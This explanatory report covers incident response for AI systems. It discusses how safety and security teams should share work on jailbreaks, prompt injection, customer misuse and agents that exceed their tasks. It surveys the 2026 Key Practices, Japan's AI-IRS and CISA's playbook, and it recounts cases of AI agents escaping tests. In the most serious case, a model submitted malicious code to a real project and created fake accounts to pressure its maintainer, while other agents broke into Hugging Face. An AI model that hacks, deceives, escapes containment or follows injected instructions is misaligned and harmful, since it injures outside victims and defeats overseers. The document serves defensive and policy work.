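A jailbreak prompts a model into giving an answer its developer wanted it to refuse. Lin and colleagues assign jailbreaks to security because someone is deliberately defeating a safeguard, and CoSAI lists them as security incidents. The argument for the safety team is that the user has not broken into anything or touched anyone else's data. The weakness is in how the model learned to refuse, or in the classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers. The people who train the model and build the classifiers can fix it.

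The severity rating depends heavily on which team leads. Microsoft rates a prompt injection by its effect on other users. For harmful content, it decides only whether to investigate and assigns no severity rating. A jailbreak that produced new instructions for a chemical weapon would therefore get the same "In Scope" label as a sufficiently offensive insult.

Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it published after putting its Claude Fable 5 model back into service. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

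- how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the last. Staff can raise the level but not lower it. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, scoring stops at 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

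This is a security team's method applied to a safety failure, and it needs both kinds of knowledge. Responders need someone who knows hacking tools to judge what the model adds to them, and someone who knows the model to judge how widely the jailbreak works. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 on the fourth axis, so part of the rating depends, a little oddly, on how well the company has kept the secret. The responders would need to score it again if the secret got out.

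Security teams expect to publish a software flaw once there is a fix, but a jailbreak may exploit something basic about the model that takes a long time to change. Companies therefore handle the most dangerous jailbreaks privately. OpenAI runs a closed programme for "universal" jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards, and has raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of this kind on a system it had not yet released.

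The safety team can also respond without shutting the model down, by making its classifiers stricter. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 by widening what it calls the safety margin, although this also blocked more harmless requests. A security team without control of the classifiers could only ban the user or ask for the whole model to go offline. For these reasons, the safety team should normally lead on jailbreaks, with security staff helping to rate the jailbreaks that are useful to hackers.

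### Prompt injection

The security team has a better claim to lead on prompt injection incidents, because the person who plants the instructions is usually attacking someone else. Microsoft rates an injection "critical" if it can steal another user's data or act with that user's privileges without the victim clicking on anything. If the victim has to click, the rating drops one level to "important". Microsoft gives no reward for reporting an injection that affects only the person who wrote it.

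OpenAI nevertheless included attacks on other people's agents in its safety programme. This can be defended because the model followed text that it should have treated only as information, and training may be the lasting remedy. Lin and colleagues class prompt injection as a security matter, but they also accept that an overly trusting model has a safety weakness that makes it easier to manipulate.

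OpenAI pays for a report only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. That rule is reasonable for payments, since models don't give the same answer every time, but it would be a bad way to decide which incidents to respond to. An injection that works one time in five would still hijack about 200 agents if 1,000 of them read the page. Security teams are used to attackers who try repeatedly, so they are less likely to apply such a threshold to incidents.

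The security team can also act faster. In CoSAI's sample playbook, responders first find out how the injection arrived. They then suspend the user's session, filter the retrieved document or disable the agent, and they alert the security operations center in all three cases. None of these steps requires retraining the model. The security team can lead the response and hand the model's weakness to the safety team, provided that someone later checks whether the safety team acted on it.

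### Misuse by a paying customer

If a customer with a valid account uses a model to write malware, nobody has hacked the developer, and the model may have worked exactly as designed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's approach, puts misuse under security, as CoSAI does with AI-written malware and phishing emails. Raunak and Cihon put misuse under safety. For example, they group a state using several accounts to run hacking operations with malfunctions rather than with attacks on AI.

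Either team could mishandle this incident. A security team that rates severity by damage to the company's own systems would give the customer's malware a rating of zero, though it may have victims worldwide. A safety team might treat the conversation as a routine jailbreak, improve the model's refusals and never investigate who the customer was or what other accounts he had.

The two teams may also disagree about when to act. Brennen's nine topics include "surveillance vs. interdiction", or whether to watch a suspect or stop him. Investigators may want to leave an account open for a few days to find its connections, while the safety team will want to close it before the model helps with anything else. The company should decide in advance how long it will watch, because it is knowingly providing the service to a suspect each extra day. Closing an account is a much smaller step than withdrawing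 a model, so a duty officer from either team could have the authority to do it.

The security team is the natural choice to lead when the customer is hacking, since it knows how hacking groups work. It lacks that advantage when a customer seeks help making a pathogen, so any biology specialists on the safety team should lead while the security team traces the accounts.

### Harmful output with no adversary

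Security teams mostly say that a harmful answer to an innocent question is not their responsibility. Nelson lists three roles that AI can have in a cybersecurity incident: a target, a deceiver, and a force-multiplier for attackers or defenders. The list does not include a system that simply fails. Anthropic's security programme excludes harmful content and invented facts.

CoSAI is less consistent. Its list of security incidents includes "abuse generation", in which harmless prompts lead to harmful output. Under its triage procedure, however, responders check whether odd behaviour "constitutes a security incident". They could decide that a chatbot being rude or dangerous without provocation does not, even though it fits the list, and the framework does not specify who should handle the case next.

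The safety team or the product's owner should lead here, but the incident may then be handled less urgently than it would have been under the security process. Microsoft's content categories include self-harm and unfair treatment, but without severity levels, it is unclear how soon to handle a report of either. The company needs a severity scale based on harm to people, and someone on the safety side who can restrict the product, even at night. The security team can still help by preserving the logs.

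### An agent that exceeds its task

When an agent does something nobody asked for, the safety team and the security team can both have a good claim to lead. OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of this behaviour if the agent performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or does something else that could cause material harm. Reports of access to features or data beyond a user's permissions go to its security programme. An agent that opens another customer's files without being asked could fit both descriptions.

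Under Anthropic's policy, a user's settings can determine whether the company treats a problem as a security vulnerability. Its coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it runs a command, and the security programme treats ways around that request as vulnerabilities. If the user has chosen to accept edits automatically, the agent can change any file in the working folder, and other software may then execute some of those files. Anthropic regards this as the user's responsibility. The agent might do equal damage in both cases, but only in the first is someone at Anthropic responsible for dealing with it.

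CoSAI's example of "rogue agentic AI" is an agent that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". The OpenAI models that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face would get the same label, so responders can't use it to decide which team leads.

In the first hours of a serious case, the security team has the tools to revoke credentials and cut network access. But it may also destroy what the safety team needs to learn why the agent acted, such as the contents of the agent's memory. In the NIST workshop abstracts, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services adds that stopping an agent mid-task can affect systems that depend on it. Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity argues that containment now has to limit what an agent has authority to do, rather than which part of the network it can reach. Someone who knows the agent's tools and permissions therefore has to be involved from the start.

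The safety team should make the final decision on whether the model goes back into use, because the next copy of the agent could behave just as badly on clean servers.

### Why definitions do not settle it

Researchers disagree about where safety ends and security begins, and partly about what the distinction is for. Lin and colleagues divide the fields by intent but admit that misuse often belongs to both. They also describe a cycle in which an attacker exploits a safety flaw and the fix for that flaw creates a new security vulnerability.

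*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* similarly places undesirable behaviour under safety and adversarial threats under security. It then examines security "through the lens of user safety", on the grounds that the two are more deeply connected than the definitions suggest.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) studies the rules that agents have to follow in standard tests and finds that the same rule can be a safety or a security requirement, depending on which source of risk one has in mind. For example, a shop might forbid its agent to refund more than a customer paid. The rule protects the shop from both a confused agent and a fraudulent customer, and one line of code can enforce it in both cases. The paper therefore keeps the two kinds of requirement together.

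These positions conflict less than they seem to. Intent matters when an engineer is choosing a defence, but much less when the engineer is writing a rule that blocks an action whatever its cause. Lin and colleagues draw a sharp boundary between safety and security, but they don't use it to argue that each team should lead its own response. They recommend integrated incident response and teams that combine security experts with safety engineers.

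The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sorts incidents for its clients into attacks on AI, misuse of AI or data, and AI failures. One of its examples of a failure is a poorly built agent that overwhelms other company systems with requests. To someone monitoring the network, this would look like a denial-of-service attack, so responders could correctly classify it as a failure only after finishing their investigation.

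### What each team brings

The security team's main advantage is that it already handles emergencies. It has staff on call, knows how to preserve evidence and has practised working with lawyers and executives under pressure. In its reporting policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports to its security programme within three business days but gives no time for reports sent to the safety address. This is weak evidence that the security team has the more developed routine.

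Critics object that security staff will look for an intruder and miss a failing model. Lambros argues in his RockCyber newsletter that ordinary monitoring of machines and networks can't detect the event that matters in a prompt injection. Better logs can partly address this objection. CoSAI recommends logging prompts, answers, retrieved documents and the tools an agent uses, and a security team could monitor all of these. However, explaining a strange answer is harder than reading it. Saul notes that recovery depends on machine-learning engineers who may never have taken part in an incident response, which is a reason to include them in drills even if security leads.

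Safety teams can explain the behaviour, or at least test explanations. They know that a model may fail in one conversation and not in the next, so they are less likely to close a report because the first attempt to reproduce the failure didn't work. They may also recognise a small failure as an example of a general one.

Safety teams lack authority. A researcher who finds a dangerous fault may have to persuade a product manager to withdraw the feature, and CoSAI's matrices don't authorize her to do more. A company can grant that authority with one sentence in its policy, but giving the team practice is harder. Someone who has never taken a live service down may act too late or, after a bad night, too readily. IAPP's *AI incident response plans* argues that the plans are no longer just for security, which is right about who should take part but doesn't settle who should lead.

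Some decisions can also be made before anyone is in command. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidental from adversarial loss of control over an AI system, with automated circuit-breakers for the first and a graduated series of stronger measures for the second. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before release, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. With either measure in place, the first few minutes of an incident would depend much less on which team responded first.

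### Four arrangements

A single team for all AI incidents avoids handovers, and nobody can dismiss a report as another team's responsibility. It suits a small company, where the same few people would handle every incident anyway. In a large company, the team will tend to adopt the outlook of the department that created it. If that is the security department, the team needs people who can investigate a biased or dangerous answer and whose careers don't depend on finding attackers.

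Under joint command, one incident commander works with a deputy from each team. This is the best arrangement for incidents involving AI agents, because they require both safety and security expertise from the first hour. It fails if every step needs both deputies' consent. The commander should be able to stop a system alone, and either deputy should be able to do so if the commander doesn't answer. The commander could be a crisis manager from outside both teams.

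If the type of cause decides who leads, the security team handles attacks and the safety team handles malfunctions. This matches people to the work they know best, and NIST has divided its planned guidance along similar lines. The division suits written guidance, because the writers can choose their examples, but it works badly during an incident while the cause is unknown, as it was for days at Hugging Face.

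Choosing the lead team by type of harm is easier early in an incident. The security team leads if the harm is to systems or data, and the safety team leads if it is to people. A complaint or an alert usually contains enough information to decide. But responders can choose the wrong team this way, as when an attacker corrupts a medical model's training data and the first sign is a patient who received bad advice. Some incidents also cause both kinds of harm.

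For a company with both teams, the most sensible approach is to choose which team leads at first by the type of harm, and to use joint command when an agent is involved or the harm is mixed. The teams can review the choice once they know the cause. This occasionally requires a handover, but it avoids delaying the response while the teams debate whether there is an attacker.

A company can check whether its arrangement is working by counting how many reports move between the teams more than once, and how many the security team closes as "not a security issue" without naming a new owner. If the same jailbreak arrives through two channels and gets two different ratings, the teams are not sharing their assessments. It is also a bad sign if the safety team regularly learns of an agent's misbehaviour only at the review afterwards. CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises, where the most useful measurement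 is how long the person on duty takes to find someone who is allowed to turn the model off.

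## Responding when the AI system itself caused the incident

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary *Key Practices* for responding to control incidents, in which an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and gets past its operator's limits. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) says the practices especially concern unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. But in its announcement, NSA (2026) urged every organisation that uses AI to adopt them. A company that rents its model could use the advice on access and monitoring, but it can't retrain the model.

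The agencies expect developers to keep consulting all five stages during an incident rather than working through them once. The table lists the practices and compares each stage with its equivalent in ordinary security.

| Stage | Key practices | Familiar from security | What changes when the agent is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff readiness | Minimal access, drills, severity scores | The agent needs clear limits, and will search for weaknesses |
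| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Watching networks and accounts | The monitor is often another AI system |
| Respond | 5. Collect and analyse evidence; 6. Mitigate and shut down | Saving logs, isolating machines | The developer can switch the intruder off |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Checking systems before they go back into use | The same agent goes back to work |
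| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify government; 10. Share information publicly | Telling customers, regulators and the public | The developer has to report harm that its own system did to others |

### Preparing

Most of the preparation is ordinary security work. Nine of the ten measures in Practice 1 cite an existing standard or guide. For example, an agent should have access only to what its task requires, and its network traffic should pass through a monitored gateway that, where possible, allows only approved addresses. The exception is that developers should give agents clear instructions on the scope and limits of the task. Security teams don't normally write rules for intruders, because malware would ignore them, but an agent may well follow them.

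The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities "frequently". An ordinary company can often leave a minor flaw on an internal server until the next scheduled maintenance, assuming that few people will look for it. A laboratory that runs a hacking test on the same network has to fix such flaws before the test begins, because the agent is skilled at finding them and can start looking immediately.

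Several measures are meant to ensure that stopping an agent ends the incident. Developers should use infrastructure once and discard it, limit communication between agents to intended channels, and look for places where an agent's work could persist. Johnson explains that agents could use such places to leave notes and collaborate in secret. If one agent leaves a file that a later agent reads, stopping the first achieves little. The worst case is an agent that copies the model's weights to a machine outside the developer's control, because the developer could then no longer switch the model off.

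Under practice 1, developers should also write a control policy that sets a response for each defined scenario, and build tools to enforce it automatically. For instance, a connection to an unapproved address might end the run immediately, while an odd but harmless command might only alert an engineer. The agencies want both people and AI systems to test these controls before developers rely on them. They would allow AI systems to test them only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems.

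Practice 2 covers severity scores, drills and outside auditors. Scoring is harder here than in ordinary security because "control incidents" range from an agent making one small payment without permission to failures of human oversight that could lead to catastrophe. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) called for emergency protocols for the catastrophic failures a year before the 2026 escapes. The agencies list severity scoring as future work, so for now each developer needs its own scale, and "level 3" at one company may mean little at another.

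The choice of auditors is also contentious. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known non-profits and private research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, to test models and respond to incidents. The critics would prefer established incident response firms. Those firms know how to investigate a break-in, but they would still need someone who understands why the model attempted it.

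### Detecting

The NSA gives three examples of control incidents: an agent contacting systems or tools it is not allowed to use, moving sensitive data somewhere it shouldn't go, and exploiting a flaw to gain access. Security teams already look for all of these. According to Johnson, cybersecurity experts thought the test environments of summer 2026 lacked adequate technical controls and outside tools to check what the models were accessing. Methods that other industries already use might therefore have made some of the escapes easier to catch or prevent.

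The bigger difference is what does the monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because people can't read that much data. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. That caution makes sense because a monitor built from a similar model might share the agent's blind spots, and it has to read text the agent wrote, which could mislead it. A plain network alarm is much cruder, but it doesn't rely on interpreting the agent's text.

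Practice 4, validating and securing the monitors, has a precedent in testing burglar alarms. One successful test is not enough for an AI monitor, because it may give a different result for the same transcript the next time. Developers also have to cover several layers where a problem could be detected or the agent blocked. Johnson lists the model, the software around it, the host machine and the wider network.

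### Collecting evidence and shutting down

In a normal intrusion, the defender can disconnect its own machines, but the attacker can still attack other targets. A developer whose agent has escaped is in a much better position because the agent usually still runs on the developer's computers. If the controls work, responders can stop it immediately. They may also have a full transcript of what it read, wrote and did, which is more than investigators usually learn about a human hacker.

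Investigators need to read the transcript carefully, though. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during a British government test. They recreated the test in simulation, examined the model's reasoning as it worked, and asked it separately about the scope of the task. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

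When an AI system causes an incident, its logged reasoning may include a statement such as "this is only a simulation". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that people who test models still treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, meaning that the model does not reliably act as intended. For the response team, this means recording the stated reason without accepting it as the cause or closing the case as a misunderstanding.

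According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to be personally involved in pausing or restarting projects, and to hear about the risks first. But an agent can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to reach an executive, so an automatic rule or the engineer on duty has to shut down an individual run. The decision to restart can wait for the executive, who is also the right person to weigh the delay to a product against the chance of another escape.

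### Why the usual repairs fall short

*We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World* (Trent, 2026) describes the routine that most security teams learned: isolate the machine, delete the malware, restore a backup and schedule a lessons-learned meeting. The meeting works for any incident, but the first three steps assume that the trouble came from outside.

Developers should patch the vulnerability an agent used to escape, but the patch does not remove the agent's tendency to look for a way out. That tendency comes from the model's weights as a whole, so engineers cannot fix it by correcting one line of code or one weight. Further training may reduce the behaviour, but it takes time and can change other behaviour too. Until the model is retrained, the agent may find a different vulnerability the next time it runs.

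Responders also like to reproduce a fault before they repair it, but a model may not repeat the behaviour when it is rerun. In the British test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about 21 percent, included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. Suppose that is the true rate, *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* reruns all look normal is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 79 percent for one rerun and still about 10 percent for ten. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the team needs *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or 13 runs. For a behaviour that appears once in a hundred runs, the team would need 299.

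The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair. If the developer retrained the model and then saw 43 clean runs in a row, the true failure rate could still be almost 7 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In practice the uncertainty is larger, because a simulated rerun differs from the original event on the live internet and the model may behave differently if it infers that no real people are involved.

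Backups are still useful for the servers the agent damaged. Restoring an older version of the model helps if someone recently tampered with the current one or a round of training went badly. Otherwise the older version has the same fault, as with the medical chatbot. Changing supplier may not help either, because other companies' models did similar things in the simulations.

This is why, under practice 7, the developer verifies and strengthens containment before letting the agent resume, but does not have to show that the model is fixed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran the July test, later reached the same view, writing in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". That is the right rule for a laboratory, which can build a stronger enclosure. It is less useful to a company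 whose agent is supposed to send emails and spend money, because tight enough containment would stop the agent from doing its job.

### Reporting

The last three practices involve sending information to different people. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the agency's May workshop, separates incident reporting from information sharing. Reporting is a formal notice to a designated government body about an event that meets set criteria. Sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that others can learn and avoid the same problem. Notifying government (practice 9) is a form of reporting, and publishing information (practice 10) is closer to sharing.

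Practice 8, telling an affected organisation, lets that organisation protect itself. This makes it more urgent than a lessons paper, and it fits neither description. Security teams are used to notifying customers whose data has leaked, but in those cases the notifying company is generally a victim as well. After a control incident, the developer has to tell an unrelated organisation that the developer's own agent broke into its systems, and will be tempted to wait until the lawyers have finished.

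The practices are voluntary, but legal deadlines apply to some of the same events. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* includes a stricter proposal, under which developers would notify the relevant government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. Apollo Research also warns that a complicated definition of an incident delays action, because the company must first work out whether the event counts. The agencies' definition might have that effect, since it requires deciding what was uninstructed and which limits were implicit. A developer could avoid the problem by giving a short early notice that an agent has reached an outside system and classifying the event later.

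### Japan's overlay

The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response*, published by Japan's AI Safety Institute in January 2026, sets out a different approach, mainly for organisations that use AI in their own business. Its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) keeps the procedure from SP 800-61 and adds two criteria. Observability, which belongs to detection and analysis, is how far staff can follow an AI system's reasons, internal state and data flow in real time. Controllability, which belongs to containment, eradication and recovery, is how far they can limit the effects of the system's autonomous behaviour.

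| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the system** | Ideal: they find the fault and isolate only that part | Limited control: they see the fault but can't intervene |
| **Staff cannot observe the system** | Limited observation: they can't find the cause, so they shut down too much | Unmanaged: they can neither find the fault nor stop it |

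The institute attributes the four phases of the response cycle to revision 3 of SP 800-61, but they come from the 2012 edition. The error doesn't matter much, because the two criteria would fit either version.

The main worry in AI-IRS is that responders will shut down more than they need to. Security teams normally contain an incident by isolating a device, an account or a process. An AI system combines a model with data and outside services, and the combination can change from one request to the next, so it is hard to know which part to isolate. Suppose a chatbot looks up answers in a company's documents, and one file accidentally contains personal data. If staff can trace which file the chatbot used, they can remove it and leave everything else running, but otherwise they may have to turn off the whole service.

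One of the institute's hypothetical cases shows how difficult it can be to find the cause of an incident when several companies are involved. A manufacturer's planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and starts an unauthorised shipment in the middle of the night. The goods are gone before staff notice. The model's developer says the model is working normally, the company that provided the agent says the command was unexpected, and the investigation stalls. In the improved version, automatic log analysis detects the abnormal command and a policy engine blocks only that task. The same two criteria apply to this case, which involves an attacker, and to another that begins with mislabelled training data and has no attacker.

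AI-IRS defines an AI incident more broadly than the October guidance. Its definition includes behaviour that unexpectedly departs from ethical norms or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate, so a discriminatory system could qualify even if it stayed within its task. The institute also observes that responders often first detect such an event as a cybersecurity incident and only later discover that the AI caused it. This is a good reason to add to the existing procedure instead of building a separate one.

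The two governments differ more sharply on using AI to supervise AI. The AI Safety Institute wants systems that learn from each incident and improve their own observation and control, and it imagines an AI "incident judge" that works out causes and limits the damage. In its mislabelled-data case, the AI finishes the response before any person steps in. That is attractive outside working hours, but the judge could make a mistake, and an overconfident diagnosis would be hard to challenge once the judge had changed the model. The American advice to combine AI monitors with people and ordinary technical controls is safer for now and easier to put into practice, as the institute presents AI-IRS as a set of concepts, not a list of best practices.

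### The British test of July 2026

AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July it was testing several models on a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard in its tests then, and that the exercise ran without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models.

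*Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of the exercise and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet, across ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but the project did not accept the code.

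AISI published an incident report on 4 August, a week after the alarm. The next day, the news article *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reported that models from both companies had behaved deceptively and harmfully in the test. AISI has since worked on the security, isolation and monitoring of its tests, and no longer enables internet access by default. On 23 October it published an investigation of the model's alignment, and Anthropic published its own analysis the same day.

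Ordinary network monitoring caught the incident when a security team spotted suspicious traffic. But the alarm revealed only part of what had happened. An agent that opens an account on a public website looks much like a person doing the same thing, so AISI had to go back through the runs to learn the extent of the problem. A laboratory that fixed the leak without reviewing the runs would have missed most of the problem.

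AISI also acknowledged that its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, which is more useful to other laboratories than blaming the model would have been. Treating the event as a security incident first and an alignment question afterwards was sensible, because the team could close the hole within days, while the researchers needed almost three months to study why the model had acted as it did.

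The statements about harm are less consistent. Bot Mutiny quotes UK AISI as saying in August that its investigations had "not evidenced" any real-world harm. By October, UK AISI was saying that "no real-world harm was caused", which is a stronger claim. Anthropic says the actions affected real people and organisations. These statements can all be true if harm means lasting damage, but someone still had to deal with a malicious submission and a group of invented people.

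The follow-up was also unusual because AISI was the tester, the responder and the government's expert on AI security. Anthropic's separate analysis provided a second opinion on the model, but the company had also developed it. Neither organisation was well placed to judge whether AISI should have run the test the way it did.

### The escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the Hugging Face break-in the same month, Hugging Face noticed first and told law enforcement and the public before OpenAI identified its own models as the cause. This reverses the order in the *Key Practices*, in which the developer detects the event and then contacts the people affected.

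OpenAI later paused some of its own work twice. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns by trial and error. A much broader pause followed on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI (2026) writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

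The second pause looks drastic for a case of limited internet access. The developer may have been cautious after a difficult summer. It may also have faced what the Japanese institute calls limited observation, where a developer that can't tell which runs have the problem has to stop them all. Eleven days without training its best models must have been expensive, and the pause shows that a developer can take a precaution of this size without a regulator's order.

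The changes OpenAI announced in November closely match the practices on containment and shutdown. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An agent can issue many commands in that time, so the system does not replace blocking dangerous connections in advance, but it is much faster than finding the right engineer by phone. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

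Anthropic had also disclosed escapes that summer, and the authorities mostly followed up with both companies together. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed them. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Congress heard Painter's evidence on monitoring that month, and the three agencies published the *Key Practices* on 16 October. In Europe, The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

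None of these bodies was set up to investigate an AI agent's escape. The Federal Trade Commission is using its power over unfair and deceptive practices, which is better suited to a company that has misled its customers than to one whose test went wrong. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests entirely outside the EU's AI Act, according to The Next Web. If they are right, the European Commission would have more power over a finished chatbot than over the far more capable and less restricted model that broke into someone's systems.

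### What the harmed organisations get

Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". He co-founded Mitiga, which sells cloud incident response, so he has a commercial interest in organisations feeling exposed. His objection still deserves an answer, because the guidance is addressed to the developers.

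Practice 8 and one measure under practice 2 mention affected parties. The measure is for developers to create a channel through which outsiders can report control incidents and send information. That channel would be very helpful to a victim who knows which company to contact, but Hugging Face knew only that an autonomous agent was inside its systems. It could have written to every large developer, but each would have needed to search its own records, and the one responsible might not yet have noticed anything.

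Developers could make this easier by publishing the network addresses their tests use. If all of an agent's traffic goes through one monitored gateway, as practice 1 recommends, a victim could compare the addresses in its logs with the published list. The comparison wouldn't work if the agent reached the internet another way or hid its origin, as with the Tor traffic in the British test. Companies could also use the list to see when a developer was testing near them, which some developers might not like.

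NIST has said that future work should clarify responsibilities across "model developers, deployers, and users". An organisation attacked by an escaped agent may be none of these, and it has no contract with the developer that it could use to get logs, help or compensation. The omission of such organisations supports Parnes's objection better than anything in the *Key Practices* themselves.

The agencies had reasons to focus on developers. Victims already have SP 800-61, and Hugging Face's response suggests that the ordinary procedure works for them. Developers lacked guidance, and only they can stop the agent. Better containment also protects all potential victims, including those too small to have a security team.

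Victims need information that only the developer has: which systems the agent reached, what it copied, where the copies are now, and whether it has stopped. A developer with a good transcript could answer most of these questions within hours, well before it understands why the agent acted. It would therefore make sense for the developer to begin practice 8 as soon as the evidence shows that the agent contacted an outside system, even though the agencies list it in the final stage. That includes contacting people who noticed nothing, since someone fooled by a fake account has no reason to complain.

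## Reporting an AI incident to CISA

A company with no legal duty to report an AI incident to the US government can still report it to CISA through the JCDC, the agency's partnership with industry. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published on 14 January 2025, explains what to send, how CISA processes the information and what the agency may do in response. The procedure suits attacks on AI systems well. If an AI system caused harm without an attacker, the company would have to leave much of the form blank, and CISA would be entitled to set the report aside as out of scope.

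### The two exercises

CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises in 2024, with a total of about 150 participants from federal agencies, industry and foreign governments. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident without touching real systems. The first exercise took place in June at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, where more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system. According to CISA, it was the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents.

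The companies included OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and several sellers of AI security tools, such as HiddenLayer and Protect AI. The FBI, the NSA and the Departments of Defense and Justice also took part. CISA's list includes no health or consumer protection agency. The participants' statements were mostly about attackers. Chris Sestito of HiddenLayer, for example, praised the value of "simulating adversarial threats against AI systems". A group with more doctors or product regulators might have designed a different form.

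The second exercise tested a draft of the playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI. Cisco, which took part in both exercises, wrote in *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* that the second ensured the playbook was practical. This is a participant's opinion, based on a simulated incident.

The exercises could have led to a broader playbook. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists capturing information "beyond conventional cybersecurity incidents" as one aim. Two of its four listed objectives refer to AI incidents in general, while the other two mention only cyber incidents. In June 2024, CISA also called the playbook the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook". By January 2025, "AI Security" in the title had become "AI Cybersecurity", and the text had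 a disclaimer about safety.

### What CISA excludes

The disclaimer places "AI safety topics, such as risks to human life, health, property, or the environment" outside the playbook's scope. CISA tells organisations to deal with these risks promptly under their own procedures, but doesn't name another agency that would take a report. Questions of fairness and ethics are also out of scope, and CISA gives no instructions for handling them.

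Read literally, the disclaimer would exclude an attack that corrupted a hospital's diagnostic model, since that would endanger patients' health. CISA can't have intended this, because its form has entries for the severity of harm and for effects on critical infrastructure, which includes hospitals. The sensible reading is that an attack is in scope even if it endangers patients, and that danger to patients isn't enough to bring a malfunction into scope.

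The playbook is entirely voluntary and does not replace any legal duty to report. CISA expects JCDC partners to follow its checklist, but it accepts incomplete reports and reports from non-partners. In its release notice, CISA asked partners to build the playbook into their incident procedures and to send comments on it.

### Filling in the form

The playbook has two checklists. The first covers handling restrictions, so before describing the incident, the company decides who may receive its information, mainly by giving it a Traffic Light Protocol label. CISA follows the label when it shares the information with other companies, federal, state and local agencies, or foreign partners. If a company marks its whole report red, CISA can hardly use it to warn anyone else. The company would do better to mark the attacker's network addresses green or clear and put the names of affected customers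 in a separate part with a stricter label.

The second checklist covers the incident itself, under nine headings. For the description, CISA asks whether the company is reporting an incident, an attempted attack, scanning or suspicious activity, and whether a vulnerability is involved. It also asks whether the company learned of the event directly and how confident it is. Stating its confidence lets a company report before it has finished investigating. CISA tells partners to share "early and often", on the grounds that root causes are hard to find in AI systems.

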